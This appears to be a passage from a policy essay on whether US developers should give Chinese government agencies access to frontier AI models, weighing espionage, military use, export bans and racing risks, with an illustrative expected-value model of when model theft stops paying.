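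*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute access to them. The paper suggests that this could ease competition between states if the body were ambitious and legitimately governed, but calls the idea speculative. Beijing might trust such a body more than an American company, but it would take years to set up, and the available models would change many times in that period.

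Access also gives the provider some visibility into how a rival government uses AI, which researchers have written less about. A provider that serves Chinese ministries learns roughly how much they use AI, when, and for what kinds of work. This information is useful, although a government that knows it is being watched will choose what to reveal.

### The case against

Military use is the objection that matters most to American officials. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Checking customers cannot keep a model's answers from reaching those agencies. The supplier could refuse obviously military requests, but much useful military work, such as planning deliveries or repairing software, looks civilian.

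In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic warned that the best models could enable automated repression on a large scale if authoritarian governments caught up with or overtook the United States. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains commercially from policies that hold them back, though it has also given up revenue by refusing Chinese customers. The essay also supports talking to China about safety, which governments can do without giving each other access to models.

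Espionage is the next concern. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated spying, and that their business often relies on providing access at enormous scale. An official Chinese account would add only one customer to hundreds of millions, but that customer would have patience, skilled engineers and a legitimate reason to ask technical questions. Suspicion of spying could end the deal even without proof. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the June order was partly motivated by fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

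That order also showed why China might not value American access much. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners too. If friendly countries can suddenly lose a model, China has to expect the same or worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable when the provider withdraws them.

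A cut-off also hurts suppliers. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 June that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched models positioned as alternatives. Fifteen days is too short to build such a model from scratch, so both companies must have started earlier, but the ban gave them an unusually good moment to find customers.

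A binding promise would help, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects promises to share benefits to be "soft" because hard commitments are probably technically infeasible. Sealed hardware is an attempt at a hard commitment, and its unsolved problems support that view for now.

China also has good models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the API price. Chan put China's best models several months or more behind. The two estimates are compatible, because a few percent on a test can take months to gain. Both describe models from before Fable 5's launch in June. The anxiety Stan reported suggests the gap in hacking ability may be wider. For most office work, though, a Chinese ministry would lose little by using a Chinese model.

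This weakens the argument about racing more than any other. Beijing is unlikely to stop funding its own developers in exchange for an account that Washington can close. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argues that America should spread its technology so widely that the world comes to depend on it. Jamison also cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its own best models. A government that regards advanced AI as a national security asset will probably try not to depend on a rival for it.

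Access could even make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower. The follower then has a better chance of winning and may join a race it would otherwise avoid. This applies more to weights, chips and training methods than to answers from an API, although a follower could also narrow the gap by training its own model to imitate those answers.

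The politics are also unfavourable. Days after the September summit produced a dialogue on AI, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Giving Chinese agencies a leading model would go much further than the cooperation he rejected.

The strongest argument for access is that the United States could trade it for something specific, because such a trade wouldn't require China to give up its own models or to trust American promises for long. It also suits the safest design, API access to a model already on sale.

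### When theft stops paying

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the claim that access reduces the motive to steal. Suppose an attempt to steal a model costs the thief 10, in arbitrary units, and has a 40% chance of yielding a model worth 100 to them. Without access, the thief gains 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 per attempt on average.

If the thief already has access worth 48, a successful theft adds only the difference:

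gain from theft = chance of success × (worth of the stolen model − worth of access) − cost

The gain from theft is then 0.4 × (100 − 48) − 10 = 10.8. Access cuts the gain by almost two-thirds, but theft remains worthwhile unless access is worth more than 75.

| Situation | Calculation | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 0.4 × 100 − 10 | 30 |
| Access worth 48 | 0.4 × 52 − 10 | 10.8 |
| Access worth 75 | 0.4 × 25 − 10 | 0 |
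| No access, but theft succeeds only 20% of the time | 0.2 × 100 − 10 | 10 |
| Access worth 48, and theft succeeds 20% of the time | 0.2 × 52 − 10 | 0.4 |
| No access, but a domestic model worth 60 | 0.4 × 40 − 10 | 6 |

Halving the chance of success reduces the gain slightly more than granting access worth 48 does, and it gives the rival nothing. A developer that can still improve its security cheaply should do so before granting access. The last row shows that access worth 48 has no effect if China already has a domestic model worth 60, because China would use its own.

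These calculations assume that a thief who fails keeps its access. If the supplier closes the account whenever it catches a failed attempt, the thief also risks losing the 48:

gain from theft = 10.8 − 0.6 × chance of being caught after failing × 48

The gain from theft falls to zero when the supplier catches 37.5% of failed attempts, and to −18 when it catches all of them. In this example, the threat to withdraw access deters theft better than the access itself does. But the threat works only if honest behaviour keeps the account open. If China expects to lose its access half the time whatever it does, access worth 48 is worth only about 24, and theft without any penalty gains 20.4. An arbitrary cut-off such as the June order therefore weakens later threats.

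The example treats China as a single decision-maker, although the spies who would steal a model may not care whether a health ministry loses its account. It covers one model and one attempt, while developers release new models every few months and a state can keep trying. It also leaves out the possibility that access might make theft easier, by showing engineers how the service behaves or bringing them into contact with the provider's staff.

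The result is misleading if China can use the model's answers to train a good copy. Access is then worth more to China, perhaps more than 75, in which case, under the formula, China no longer has a motive to steal. But the supplier has still lost much of what it was trying to protect.

The formula also counts only the rival's gains. If everything China gains is an equal loss to the United States, the United States loses 40 on average from an attempted theft, because it has a 40% chance of losing 100. It would lose 75 for certain by granting enough access to make theft pointless. On these numbers, the United States should accept the risk of theft unless granting access also earns it something it could not otherwise get, such as revenue, information or a concession.
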